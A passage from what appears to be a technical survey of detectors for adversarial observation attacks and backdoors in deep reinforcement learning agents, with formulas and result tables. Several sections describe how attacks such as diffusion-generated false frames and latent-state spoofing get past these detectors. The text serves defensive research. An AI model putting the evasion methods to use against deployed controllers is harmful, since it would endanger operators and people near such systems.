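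The size of the perturbations may explain part of the gap, since He and colleagues note that their FGSM attack left visible noise. The shape of the perturbations probably matters too. EPS-AD caught only 43% of the AdvRL-GAN perturbations in Pong, and Layer Regression caught 34%. *Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (2024) similarly reports that generative attacks on photographs make more natural-looking changes, which are harder for current detectors to catch.

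Layer Regression is also poorly suited to these agents because it relies on a perturbation growing as it passes through many layers. The Atari policies that He and colleagues attacked have just two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer before the output, which leaves little distance between the "early" layers and the "late" one. EPS-AD doesn't depend on the policy's depth, but it needs a diffusion model suited to the input. A model trained on photographs could score every game screen as unusual, attacked or not, so a defender would normally have to train one on clean frames from the game.

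### What a single observation leaves out

To recognise an attacked observation, a detector needs information about what the clean one would have looked like. Feature squeezing and the odds-ratio test get this information from the suspect image, by filtering the image or adding noise to it. The autoencoder and EPS-AD get it from clean images in general. Neither source provides much information about what a particular agent should be observing at a given moment.

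A detector has much better information to work with in a sequential task. Earlier frames show where the ball was and which way it was going, and the rules of the game determine where it goes next. The agent's actions help too. A frame in which the paddle has moved up may look normal, and the detector can tell that something is wrong only if it knows the agent chose to move down. Most perturbations are too faint to change where the paddle or ball appears, but a detector can still catch them by predicting the frame and comparing the action the policy would choose for it with the action it would choose for the observed frame, as Lin and colleagues' detector does.

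The detectors from image classification have some access to past frames, because an Atari policy receives four frames at once. Feature squeezing, dropout, the odds-ratio test and Layer Regression all run the policy on that stack. But none of them checks whether each frame follows from the one before or uses the agent's actions.

Lin and colleagues' autoencoder baseline gives some idea of how much this information helps. The autoencoder had the same design as their frame-prediction network, without the part that takes in actions, and they trained it on the same amount of data. The frame-prediction detector still did better. The information may not explain the whole difference, because the frame-prediction detector compares action probabilities, while the autoencoder baseline compares pixels.

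The main advantage of single-image detectors is that they need no model of the environment. Lin and colleagues' method requires a network that can accurately predict the next frame, which is harder in the physical world than in a game. Feature squeezing needs only a filter and a threshold. Single-image detectors can also check the first observation of an episode, when there is no history to predict from.

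Some of these detectors still depend on the input being an image. A median filter makes sense for pixels because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but in a list of measurements a temperature may be next to a voltage. Dropout, the odds-ratio test and Layer Regression work on the network's outputs or hidden values, so a defender could apply them to a controller that reads such a list. Mumcu and Yilmaz have used Layer Regression on speech and video. Lin and colleagues suggested combining their frame-prediction detector with detectors that examine a single input, because the two use different information.

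## Can an agent spot a false observation by predicting what it should see?

A detector can predict the next observation from earlier observations and the agent's actions, then compare the prediction with the observation that arrives. If they disagree, the agent can act on the prediction instead of the suspect observation.

### Comparing actions

Lin and colleagues introduced this idea for neural network policies in 2017 and named their method Visual Foresight. At each step t, it works as follows:

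1. A prediction network takes the last few observations and actions and outputs a predicted current frame, x̂ₜ.
2. The policy runs on the predicted frame and on the observed frame xₜ, which gives two lists of action probabilities.
3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two lists (the L1 distance): D = Σₐ |π(a | x̂ₜ) − π(a | xₜ)|.
4. If D exceeds a threshold H, the detector raises an alarm and the agent acts on the predicted frame. Otherwise it acts on the observed one.

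D lies between 0 and 2. Suppose a Pong agent can move up, stay or move down, and H is 0.5. The policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for the predicted frame. A clean observed frame might give 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06, so D = 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04 and the detector raises no alarm. An attacked frame might give 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, so D = 0.70 + 0 + 0.70 = 1.40. The detector then raises an alarm, and the agent most likely moves up, as it would have without the attack.

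A bad prediction can also cause a false alarm. If the predicted frame is blurred and the ball is missing, the policy might give the three actions probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33. D between this frame and the clean frame above is then 0.90, so the agent ignores the correct observation and acts on the wrong prediction.

The past frames that the prediction network uses may also be under attack. Lin and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the attacker designed the perturbations to fool the policy and not the prediction network, an assumption the whole method depends on.

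In the prediction network, an encoder compresses the past frames, a middle layer combines the result with the action, and a decoder generates the next frame. Lin and colleagues recorded the million training frames for each game while the agent chose a random action 30% of the time, which gave the network examples of situations a skilled agent rarely reaches. They trained the network to predict one step ahead at first, then three steps, then five.

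Visual Foresight compared favourably with the image-classification detectors in tests on five Atari games, with three DQN agents per game. The attacker altered half of all steps with ε = 0.003, and the tests counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action. The paper gives no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so a later re-test on Pong and Freeway is useful.

The agents also kept much of their reward by acting on the predicted frames, even when the attacker attacked a large share of the steps. Taking a random action after each alarm worked much less well, so the benefit came from the prediction itself and not just from ignoring the attacked frame.

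Detection was better when the predictions were more accurate. In Pong, Lin and colleagues saved the prediction network at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 iterations, and ran the detector with each version. Versions with a lower mean squared error per pixel had a higher average precision. The experiment covered only Pong, which is very predictable. Pixel error is also an imperfect measure of prediction quality, because the ball takes up only a pixel or two of the 7,056 in a frame. A network could leave the ball out and still have a low average error, but the policy would then be missing the most important object on the screen.

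### Comparing observations

Xiong and colleagues (2022) compare the observations themselves. Their detector for simulated robots is a variational autoencoder, which compresses each observation into a probability distribution and rebuilds it from a random sample. It is also recurrent, meaning that it keeps a memory of earlier observations. They trained it on clean data from 10,000 runs of 1,000 observations each for the three smaller robots, and from 20,000 runs for Ant and Humanoid.

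The detector raises an alarm when the largest error in any single input passes a threshold C:

maxᵢ |oᵢ − o′ᵢ| > C,

where o is the observation and o′ the rebuilt version. Taking the largest error means that one badly wrong joint angle is enough for an alarm, even if the other inputs are normal. This is a looser check than a forecast, because the network has access to the observation it is rebuilding. It also doesn't use the agent's actions.

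A second network of the same design, the denoiser, restores the observation after an alarm. It learns from clean recordings and attacked copies of them, with the clean version as its target output. The policy does not change, and it receives the original observation when there is no alarm.

The tests used four attacks. The first pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice, and the second searches for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The third is a trained attacker, and the fourth uses a planner to choose harmful actions, then alters the observations to make the agent take those actions. Only the first two supplied training examples for the denoiser. The table gives the rewards for agents trained with TD3 and PPO. The percentage in the third column is the share of the undefended agent's reward that remains when the defence runs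 without an attack.

| Robot | Algorithm | No attack, with defence | Under attack, no defence (mean of four attacks) | Under attack, with defence (mean of four attacks) | Under attack, with defence (worst of four attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,506 (97%) | 812 | 2,912 | 2,219 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,201 (100%) | 359 | 3,001 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 4,712 (100%) | 545 | 4,411 | 4,005 |
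| Walker2d | PPO | 3,980 (99%) | 1,324 | 2,414 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 8,935 (91%) | 1,548 | 8,607 | 8,174 |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 7,634 (95%) | 961 | 4,644 | 3,765 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5,804 (100%) | 47 | 3,298 | 2,137 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,538 (97%) | 62 | 4,129 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid | TD3 | 5,438 (98%) | 473 | 4,786 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 4,429 (97%) | 437 | 2,999 | 1,695 |

The defence raised the reward for every robot under every attack, but by widely varying amounts. HalfCheetah with TD3 kept at least 8,174 of its 8,935 points, while Ant with PPO fell from 5,538 to 1,042 under its worst attack. These figures are for an attacker who does not know about the defence; the paper also tests one who does. Compared with ATLA, a robust training method that trains the agent against a learned attacker, the defence had a higher mean reward under attack in six of the ten cases and a higher worst-case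 reward in five.

The detector classified at least 95% of clean observations correctly for every robot. At 95%, it would raise about 50 false alarms in a clean run of 1,000 observations. That would make it useless for warning a human operator, but here a false alarm only gives the policy a restored observation, which is usually close to the original. The detector missed less than 4% of attacked observations in most cases. Its lowest F1 score was 0.82, for Hopper with PPO, where it missed almost no attacked observations but about three in ten alarms were false.

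These rates may be optimistic because Xiong and colleagues used attacked observations to choose the threshold, which a defender with only clean runs cannot do. They first brought the share of missed attacks close to zero and then maximized the F1 score.

The paper also proves a limit on the damage that remains after restoration. If ô is the attacked observation and den(ô) the restored one, the loss in value is at most

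β · max ‖den(ô) − o‖₂,

where the maximum is over all clean observations o and all attacks within the bound. A more accurate denoiser therefore gives a stronger guarantee. The constant β grows with how sharply the policy's output can change when its input changes, so for a very sensitive policy even a small restoration error leaves room for a large loss.

In the tests, the denoiser's mean error under the first attack was between 0.022 and 0.057 per input, compared with perturbation bounds of 0.075 to 0.15. The error was about the same for the two attacks missing from its training data. However, the guarantee depends on the worst-case error, which these averages do not show.

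### When each comparison fails

Whether a detector should compare actions or observations depends partly on the size of the perturbation. Lin and colleagues' perturbations were smaller than one grey level, so comparing pixels would not distinguish them from ordinary prediction errors. Comparing actions is more likely to reveal them because the attacker designed them to change the action, and the policy turns a faint pattern into a large difference in action probabilities. The perturbations in the robot tests were at least 25 times larger, and a running robot's joint angles follow a regular pattern, so the reconstruction error alone was enough to detect the attack.

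Comparing actions also avoids alarms over harmless differences. If the prediction network predicts the wrong digit in the score display, the pixels differ, but a policy that ignores the score chooses the same action. The same is true of a change in background or lighting that the policy has learned to ignore. A detector that compares observations would flag all of these differences.

The reverse error is more dangerous: a detector that compares observations can miss a small change that has a large effect on the action. If a walking robot's policy switches abruptly from leaning forward to leaning back at a certain angle, an attacker may need to change the reported angle only slightly, and that change can stay below the alarm threshold. The defender could lower the threshold, but ordinary variation would then cause more false alarms.

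Comparing actions is less reliable when the policy is sensitive, because a slightly wrong prediction can produce a very different action. It can also miss attacks when two actions are almost equally good. If the probabilities change from 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 to 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, the preferred action changes but D is only 0.04. Under Lin and colleagues' scoring rule, this is a successful attack and the lack of an alarm is a miss. The changed action would often do the agent little harm, although repeated small losses could add up.

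Neither comparison detects the attack if the false observations form a believable sequence, because the prediction then continues that sequence and the predicted and observed frames match. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues tested attacks designed to produce such a sequence.

### Restoring every observation with a diffusion model

Some later methods use a diffusion model to restore every observation before it reaches the policy, instead of flagging false ones. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) does this for simulated robots. At each step, its model uses the agent's last action and the restored observations from earlier steps to remove the perturbation from the current observation over several rounds. It does this 50 times in parallel and averages the results.

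Using restored observations keeps much of the attack out of the model's memory, but an error in one restoration can carry over into later ones. With standard training, these errors accumulated so much that performance got worse as training went on. Yang and Xu instead trained the model on sequences of its own outputs. For Hopper, sequences longer than six steps brought almost no further gain.

Restoration greatly helped agents trained with CQL, an algorithm that learns only from recorded data. The benchmark is scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Under an attack designed to change the action as much as possible, restoration raised the score from 32.1 to 88.9 in Hopper and from 19.7 to 78.4 in Walker2d, compared with 96.9 and 79.9 without an attack. Restoration helped some other agents less. Under the same attack, a Hopper agent trained on expert data with another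 algorithm, Diffusion QL, scored 36.8 without restoration and 37.1 with it.

The attacks were also fairly weak, because the attacker tried 20 random perturbations at each step and kept the most harmful one, without using gradients. But it made that choice after restoration, so it had some knowledge of the defence.

A defender who drops the alarm must still judge whether there is an attack and how large it is. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that the user has to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each size and type of noise. A defender would not normally know the size or type in advance. The paper also reports that a simple use of the method relies on knowing the true initial state and performs poorly.

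*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) introduces DP-DQN, a method for Atari. It adds a little random noise to the observed frames, then uses a diffusion model trained on clean frames to remove the noise and the perturbation together. This produces several candidates for the true frame, and the agent chooses the action whose worst estimated value across the candidates is highest. Unlike Visual Foresight, DP-DQN starts from the suspect frame and does not use past actions to restore it.

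DP-DQN withstood much larger perturbations than earlier defences. At ε = 15/255, twenty times the bound that Lin and colleagues used, its standard version scored between 19.3 and 19.7 in Pong under three attacks. An undefended agent scored −21, and agents with robust training scored within a point of that. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, DP-DQN scored about 29 under the same attacks, while the undefended agent scored 0. However, the defence made the agent slow to run and lowered its scores when there was no attack, from 21 to 19.9 in Pong and from 34 to 28.8 in Freeway. A faster diffusion model reduced the running time, with similar scores.

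In Pong, the restoration accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Under the strongest of the three attacks, the diffusion model alone scored 18.8, the cautious choice of action alone scored −21, and the two together scored 19.3. For a small grid world where the agent reads its position as numbers, Sun and Zheng replaced the diffusion model with a recurrent network that estimates the true position from past observations and actions. Combining the two parts helped much more here. Under attack, the network alone scored 45.7, the cautious choice alone scored −71, and the two together scored 176.

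They suggest that the two kinds of input differ because a perturbed Atari frame is almost never one the game could produce, so a diffusion model can recognise and remove the noise. A perturbed position in the grid world is usually another valid position, so only the history can show that the agent is unlikely to be there. Many controllers outside games read short lists of measurements, and are closer to the grid world in this respect.

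*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on image-based agents that removes the advantage noisy frames give the defender. The attack uses a diffusion model to generate false frames that look realistic and fit the preceding frames but change something important, such as whether there is a pedestrian on a crossing. It has no perturbation bound of the usual kind, and it assumes the attacker knows the true state in real time and has access to the agent's policy and defences.

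The two restoration methods did badly against it. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 21.8 when the false frames followed the true history and 10.6 when they followed an imaginary one. An agent that always moves forward, whatever is on the screen, scores about 21, so with the imaginary history DP-DQN would have done better by ignoring its observations. In Pong, DP-DQN scored about −21 in both cases, and Yang and Xu's method scored −14.0 with the true history and −20.6 with the imaginary one.

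The result was similar in AirSim, a driving simulator. An agent that scored 40.3 without an attack scored 18.8 with DP-DQN when the false frames followed the true history, and 4.8 when they followed an imaginary one. But Sun and colleagues point out that a single trustworthy observation can expose an imaginary history, because that history drifts far from what is really happening. False frames that follow the true history are closer to reality, but objects in them may vanish abruptly, which a detector with enough knowledge of the environment could detect.

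### Checking observations with a world model

Many newer agents already learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions, and use it for training or planning. A detector can use this model, so there is no need to train a separate prediction network. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept the world model of an agent called DreamerV3 running after training. At each step it predicts the next 16 observations. The score is the average absolute difference between the predicted and real observations, so the full score is available only 16 steps later.

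The error rose when Domberg and Schildbach increased gravity by 50% for a simulated walking robot and when they altered an arm's elbow joint. It also peaked clearly when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick in flight, although its normal level was higher and more variable than in simulation. These are faults and physical disturbances, not attacks, but they matter because they include one of the few tests of prediction error on real hardware, and because noise hid some of the changes. Often one or two measurements were clearly wrong, but averaging the error over all measurements hid this. Domberg and Schildbach suggest monitoring measurements individually or in small groups, which is similar to Xiong and colleagues' use of the largest error. For images, they advise against relying on raw pixel differences.

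Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid pixels and do not need a hand-set threshold. Their detector works with the world model's internal code for the current situation, z. Let h be the model's memory of the past, x the current image and h₀ an empty memory. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The detector raises an alarm when

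KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] > KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)].

The left side measures how much the image changes the model's prediction from the past. The right side measures how much the image helps the model when it has no memory. In familiar conditions, a trained model predicts most of what it receives, so the left side is small. An unfamiliar image can raise the left side and lower the right.

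The tests used altered versions of grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, including a version of Freeway with invisible cars. The method did better than an earlier detector that needs a threshold for each environment. But Zollicoffer and colleagues looked for permanent changes, not for an attacker who tries to keep the difference small.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, November 2026) tests such an attacker against LeWorldModel, which compresses each camera image into 192 numbers and plans by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to the compressed goal image. In a task where the model has to push a T-shaped block into place, a perturbation of 4/255 to the goal image made it register the block in the wrong place and cut its success rate from 87% to 32%. Random noise of twice the size had almost no effect.

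LeWorldModel has a "surprise" score, the error between the predicted and the observed code. The score can detect isolated false frames, but Bhosikar and colleagues found that it works poorly when the false frames are consistent over time. It does not protect the goal image, because the model never predicts the goal.

These results limit how far we can generalize Lin and colleagues' finding that their distance stayed high through attacks of 200 consecutive frames. Their attacker computed each perturbation separately, without trying to keep the sequence consistent, and their prediction network was separate from the policy. In LeWorldModel, the planner and the surprise score use the same encoder, which compresses the image, so an attacker who fools the encoder affects both.

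*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) proves that a better predictor cannot solve this problem. If the encoder gives an attacked image of one situation the same code as an image of another, the predictor has to make the same forecast for both, and at least one forecast is wrong if the situations lead to different outcomes. The paper recommends training the encoder on attacked images to make it robust, which made all four world models tested significantly more robust. A detector could also use its own encoder, so that the attacker would have to mislead two networks with the same perturbation.

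## Can the policy network's own response reveal an attack?

Prediction and restoration both require a second network that has learned how the environment behaves. Some detectors use the policy network itself instead. They measure how its output changes when the input changes slightly, how much each input feature contributes to the action, or which internal units are active, and compare the result with the same measurement when there is no attack.

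### The curvature test

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's 2023 detector measures how the policy's output bends around the current observation x₀. It starts from a cost J, the cross-entropy between the policy and a target distribution τ over actions:

J(x, τ) = −Σₐ τ(a) log π(a | x).

For the target, the detector uses the policy's own top action at x₀, called a\*. All of τ's weight is then on a\*, and the cost reduces to J(x) = −log π(a\* | x). This is close to 0 when the policy is nearly certain of a\* and grows as the probability of a\* falls. At each decision, the detector does the following:

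1. It computes the gradient g of J at x₀.
2. It takes a small step η = δ · sign(g) / ‖g‖₂, where δ is a fixed constant.
3. It predicts the cost after the step as if J were a straight line: J(x₀) + g · η.
4. It runs the policy on x₀ + η and subtracts the prediction from the true cost: L(x₀) = J(x₀ + η) − J(x₀) − g · η.
5. It raises an alarm if L is more than t standard deviations from its mean over a clean run.

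L is zero if the cost follows a straight line along the step, and negative if it bends below that line. In the Atari tests, L was generally negative and stayed close to its mean on clean observations, but was clearly larger on attacked ones.

Suppose the cost is 0.10 and the straight line predicts 0.60 after the step. The true cost after the step might be 0.25 at a clean observation, giving L = −0.35, and 0.55 at an attacked one, giving L = −0.05. If the clean run gave a mean of −0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the clean value is 0.3 standard deviations from the mean and the attacked value is 4.7. With a threshold of t = 3, only the attacked observation raises an alarm.

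The test needs one gradient and two policy evaluations per decision, only slightly more computation than an FGSM attack, so it should fit easily between an Atari agent's decisions. It steps along the gradient's sign because finding the most negative curvature exactly would take far longer. The exact search requires the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which has about 797 million entries for an input of 28,224 numbers.

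### Why attacked observations should bend less

The argument for the test is that an attacker searches near the true observation for one at which the policy prefers a wrong action. If the loss for that action still curved sharply downwards in some direction, a small further move would lower it, and the search would have continued. Training adjusts the network's weights over all the observations it encounters, so there is no reason to expect a clean observation to be a point where such a search would stop.

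Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen make this precise by assuming that the attacker minimises

f(x) = J(x, τ) + D(x),

where τ is now the attacker's target and D is a convex function that measures distance from the true observation. Let c be an upper limit on the curvature of D in any direction. The proposition states that if the attacked observation x\* is a local minimum of f, then the most negative curvature of J there is at least −c:

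λ_min(∇²J(x\*, τ)) ≥ −c.

The proof is short. At a local minimum, f cannot curve downwards in any direction. Let v be the direction of unit length in which J has its most negative curvature. Then

0 ≤ vᵀ∇²f(x\*)v = λ_min(∇²J(x\*, τ)) + vᵀ∇²D(x\*)v ≤ λ_min(∇²J(x\*, τ)) + c,

and moving c to the other side gives the result.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge that real attacks only approximately satisfy the local-minimum assumption. FGSM takes a single step, an iterated attack may stop before it reaches a minimum, and several attacks minimise something other than f. They argue that any attack that has to stay near the true observation is implicitly solving a similar problem, and the measured values of L support this.

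The proposition also doesn't cover clean observations, and the finding that they bend more is experimental. It doesn't cover failed attacks either, because it concerns the attacker's target action, while the detector computes the cost for the action the policy prefers, which is the target action only if the attack succeeds.

Another difficulty is that the usual Atari policy network combines linear operations with units that replace negative values with zero, so its raw outputs are piecewise linear. Within one linear piece, the cross-entropy can curve only upwards. The proposition is then trivially true for both clean and attacked observations, and L can be negative only when the step crosses from one linear piece to another. The proof is therefore better read as a guide to the cost's overall shape across the length of the step, which makes the choice of δ more important than one would expect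 from the formula.

### Results in seven games

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also tested a simpler, first-order version. It adds random noise η to the observation and measures the change in cost, J(x₀ + η) − J(x₀), which takes two policy evaluations and no gradient. If the cost were close to linear, this change would average zero for both clean and attacked observations, and only its spread would differ. In practice, the two averages were far apart. The linear approximation was evidently failing, so they went on to measure its error directly.

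The table gives the percentage of attacked observations that each version caught at a false positive rate of 1%, with the second-order test first:

| Game | FGSM | FGSM with momentum | Nesterov momentum | DeepFool | Elastic net | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 99.7 / 99.0 | 99.8 / 95.2 | 99.5 / 99.0 | 91.4 / 84.1 | 77.7 / 68.5 | 91.0 / 69.5 |
| RoadRunner | 100 / 84.3 | 100 / 86.3 | 98.9 / 71.4 | 99.6 / 84.7 | 94.3 / 45.4 | 98.8 / 59.4 |
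| Alien | 100 / 80.3 | 100 / 99.1 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 99.3 / 93.6 | 87.5 / 56.1 | 94.5 / 64.2 |
| Seaquest | 99.5 / 93.1 | 98.5 / 98.1 | 95.2 / 97.9 | 86.0 / 77.7 | 68.7 / 50.2 | 72.3 / 51.6 |
| Boxing | 99.4 / 79.3 | 91.0 / 82.7 | 86.5 / 74.6 | 95.1 / 92.8 | 77.0 / 74.3 | 85.6 / 78.5 |
| Pong | 100 / 62.2 | 100 / 62.2 | 100 / 63.3 | 88.9 / 79.6 | 73.6 / 36.1 | 85.0 / 49.4 |
| Robotank | 99.9 / 41.3 | 98.5 / 47.0 | 95.4 / 57.4 | 90.0 / 26.8 | 81.5 / 21.2 | 71.3 / 11.9 |

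The second-order test detected at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations in every game. It did better than the first-order test in 40 of the 42 comparisons, and the differences in the other two, both with Nesterov momentum, were small. Its main advantage is consistency. The first-order test nearly matched it in Riverraid under some attacks but detected only 12% of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations in Robotank.

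Both versions had more trouble with Carlini and Wagner's attack and with the elastic net attack, which adds a penalty that concentrates the change in fewer pixels. The second-order test still caught between 71.3% and 98.8% of Carlini and Wagner attacks and between 68.7% and 94.3% of elastic net attacks, far more than the odds-ratio baseline. These two attacks fit the form of f best, and the limit c may explain why they are still the hardest to detect, though nobody appears to have tested this. Carlini and Wagner's objective multiplies the success term by a weight w, and dividing through by w leaves a distance term of ‖x − x₀‖²/w, with curvature 2/w. An attack designed mainly to keep the change small uses a small w, so the proposition allows a lot of negative curvature.

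These rates are all for attackers who ignore the detector; perturbations designed to evade it were caught less often. The defender needs no examples of attacks. The same procedure worked in all seven games, which is good evidence that the detector transfers between Atari games when the defender refits the threshold.

The evidence is limited because every agent tested used double DQN and chose from a short list of actions. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen expect the argument to extend to any model that turns a high-dimensional input into a probability distribution. Continuous actions are an obstacle, though, because many policies for them output the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width. If the test uses the action at that centre as its target, the loss is already at its minimum for the current observation, so the gradient is zero and the test has no direction in which to step. The test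 would need a different loss for a robot or power controller with such a policy.

No independent replication of the curvature test appears to have been published by December 2026. The closest follow-up, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), looks for directions in which a policy is unstable but does not try to detect attacks. In its experiments, robustly trained policies had different unstable directions from ordinary ones, and their instability varied much more over time. If L also varies more in these policies, its standard deviation over the clean run would be larger and the test would miss more attacks. A defender who uses the curvature test on a robustly trained policy should therefore measure the test's detection rate again.

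### Explaining the action

To detect attacks on the simulated drone, Hickling and colleagues use a method for explaining a network's decisions. Their detectors examine how much each input contributed to the turning rate, on the theory that an attack changes these contributions more visibly than it changes the image. For a clean depth image, the important pixels should lie along the edges of obstacles. An attack should shift importance to the pixels it alters.

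The contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. For input i, the value is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when the network has only the inputs in S. This is the average effect of adding input i, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the drone would not turn without any input, would turn at 10 degrees per second given only the bearing to its goal, at 30 given only the depth image, and at 20 given both. The bearing's value is then (10 − 0)/2 + (20 − 30)/2 = 0, and the image's is (30 − 0)/2 + (20 − 10)/2 = 20. Together they account for the whole turn.

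An image has far too many subsets to calculate this exactly, so Hickling and colleagues used DeepSHAP, which estimates the values by passing contributions backwards through the network. Their first detector calculates one value for each pixel in the last five depth images, 163,840 in all, and gives them to a convolutional network that classifies the input as clean or attacked. It was right 80% of the time on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked observations. But calculating the values took 13 to 21 seconds per step, while the policy needed about 0.05 seconds.

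The second detector explains the turn using the 48 outputs of a hidden layer that depends only on the depth images. A recurrent network then detects sudden changes in those 48 values over ten steps. This cut the time to about 0.02 seconds and raised the accuracy to 90%, or 91% on the validation data. The improvement shows that an explanation can be useful without going back to individual pixels, which matters for any system that has to respond in real time.

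These accuracies are hard to compare with the curvature results. Both drone detectors were trained and tested on attacks made with the basic iterative method, using labelled examples for training, so the results don't show how well they would detect unfamiliar attacks. Half the test observations were clean, so guessing would score 50%. A simpler classifier reached only 56% in a preliminary test. However, some of the attacks barely affected the drone. Large changes in its turning rate occurred in only about 61% of cases, and Hickling and colleagues suggest this as a reason the first detector did no better.

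An accuracy of 90% also leaves the false alarm rate unclear. If the error rate were the same on clean and attacked observations, one clean step in ten would raise an alarm. The procedure stops the drone at the first alarm, so a clean flight would last about ten steps on average if the errors were independent. A practical version would need a much lower false alarm rate or a less drastic response.

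### Reading the hidden layers

A detector can also skip the explanation and check whether the network's activations (its internal values) are typical of clean operation. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) gave an early indication that this might work. It trained opponents to beat a fixed agent by behaving oddly in a shared environment. The agent's activations against these opponents differed significantly from those against normal opponents, and were usually more scattered from one step to the next. Nobody had altered the agent's observations, so unusual activations alone do not prove that the input has been tampered with.

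*A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns the idea into a detector for Atari agents. It groups clean observations by the action the policy chooses and, for each action a, records the average activations μₐ in the second-to-last layer. The score of a new observation is its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest group:

M(x) = minₐ (h(x) − μₐ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μₐ),

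where h(x) is the list of activations and Σ describes how they normally vary, singly and together. A deviation therefore counts for more in a unit that is usually steady. A robust version of the method estimates the averages and the variation in a way that a few odd observations cannot distort, which would help if the supposedly clean run contained some faults or attacks.

The method detects random noise and unfamiliar situations as well as attacks, and it was effective in experiments on Atari games. It assumes that the activations for each action follow a bell-shaped distribution. If they do not, a threshold derived from that assumption may give a different false positive rate than intended, so a defender would do better to set the threshold from the scores in a clean run. *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extended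 the tests to classical control tasks and driving scenarios, so this method has been tested in a wider range of environments than the curvature test.

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues also study a driving agent in *Detecting Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their agent drives on a simulated highway and receives a table with the position and speed of each nearby vehicle. It learned with PPO and chooses among five actions, such as changing lane or slowing down. The attacks use projected gradient descent to make it brake constantly, accelerate constantly or switch back and forth between lanes.

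The detector uses the activations of both hidden layers, which the policy computes anyway, so the only extra computation is scoring them. Pintor and colleagues fitted eleven standard outlier detectors to 500 clean observations, each from a different drive, and tested them on 1,000 clean observations and 1,000 from each attack. Eight of the eleven reached an AUROC of 1.00 on all three attacks. The weakest, which treats each activation separately, scored 0.90 to 0.91.

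These high scores are partly due to the size of the perturbation. They are for the largest attack tested, with a total change (the square root of the summed squares) of up to 3.0 on inputs between 0 and 1. If the table listed five vehicles with four numbers each, every number could change by 0.67. A change that large could move a vehicle most of the way across the agent's field of view, and a detector might well notice it in the table itself. Pintor and colleagues did not run the same outlier detectors on the raw observations, so it is unclear how much using the hidden layers improves detection.

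They also measured crashes, using one of the best detectors at a false positive rate of 10%. An alarm ended the drive, as if the car had pulled over into an emergency lane, and this prevented the crashes that the attacks would have caused. But a drive lasts up to 40 steps, and if errors were independent, a 10% false positive rate would end 98.5% of clean 40-step drives. False alarms probably cluster, because consecutive steps are similar, so the true share would be lower. Even so, a car that pulls over on most drives will rarely crash, whether or not its detector recognises attacks.

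Backdoors are a different test of whether activations can reveal an attack, because the attacker can make the trigger look like part of the environment. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, first used a missing tile in Breakout as a trigger. An earlier defence that removes unusual patterns from the image failed to remove it. They then trained an agent to travel across a grid world with lava squares, but to walk into the lava whenever certain squares formed a cross.

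Their detector records the normal activation range of 64 units over 10,000 clean episodes, then counts how many activations fall outside it. The best version used the range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile and caught 92% of episodes with the trigger, with a false positive rate of 3%. The highest AUROC among the versions was 0.98. So activations can reveal an attack even when nothing in the image looks out of place. But the result may not carry over to observation attacks, because tampered training taught this policy to respond to the cross, probably strongly, while an observation attack has to exploit weaknesses left by ordinary training.

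All these methods require access to the policy's internals, which an operator who buys a finished controller may not have. Guo and Huang's 2026 backdoor detector uses only observations and actions. It estimates how unfamiliar each observation-action pair is, given a record of clean episodes, and reached an average AUROC of 0.856 for triggers added to the observation. Vyas and colleagues' best figure is higher, but they classified whole episodes in one grid world, whereas Guo and Huang classified single steps in several games. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same agents and attacks.

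## Can an attack be recognised from the agent's behaviour over time?

An operator who has no access to the policy's internals can still record what the agent does. A trained agent acts in fairly regular patterns, and an attack that changes enough of its actions will disturb those patterns. But detection is slow, because a detector needs many steps to tell a disturbed pattern from ordinary variation.

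### Counting pairs of actions

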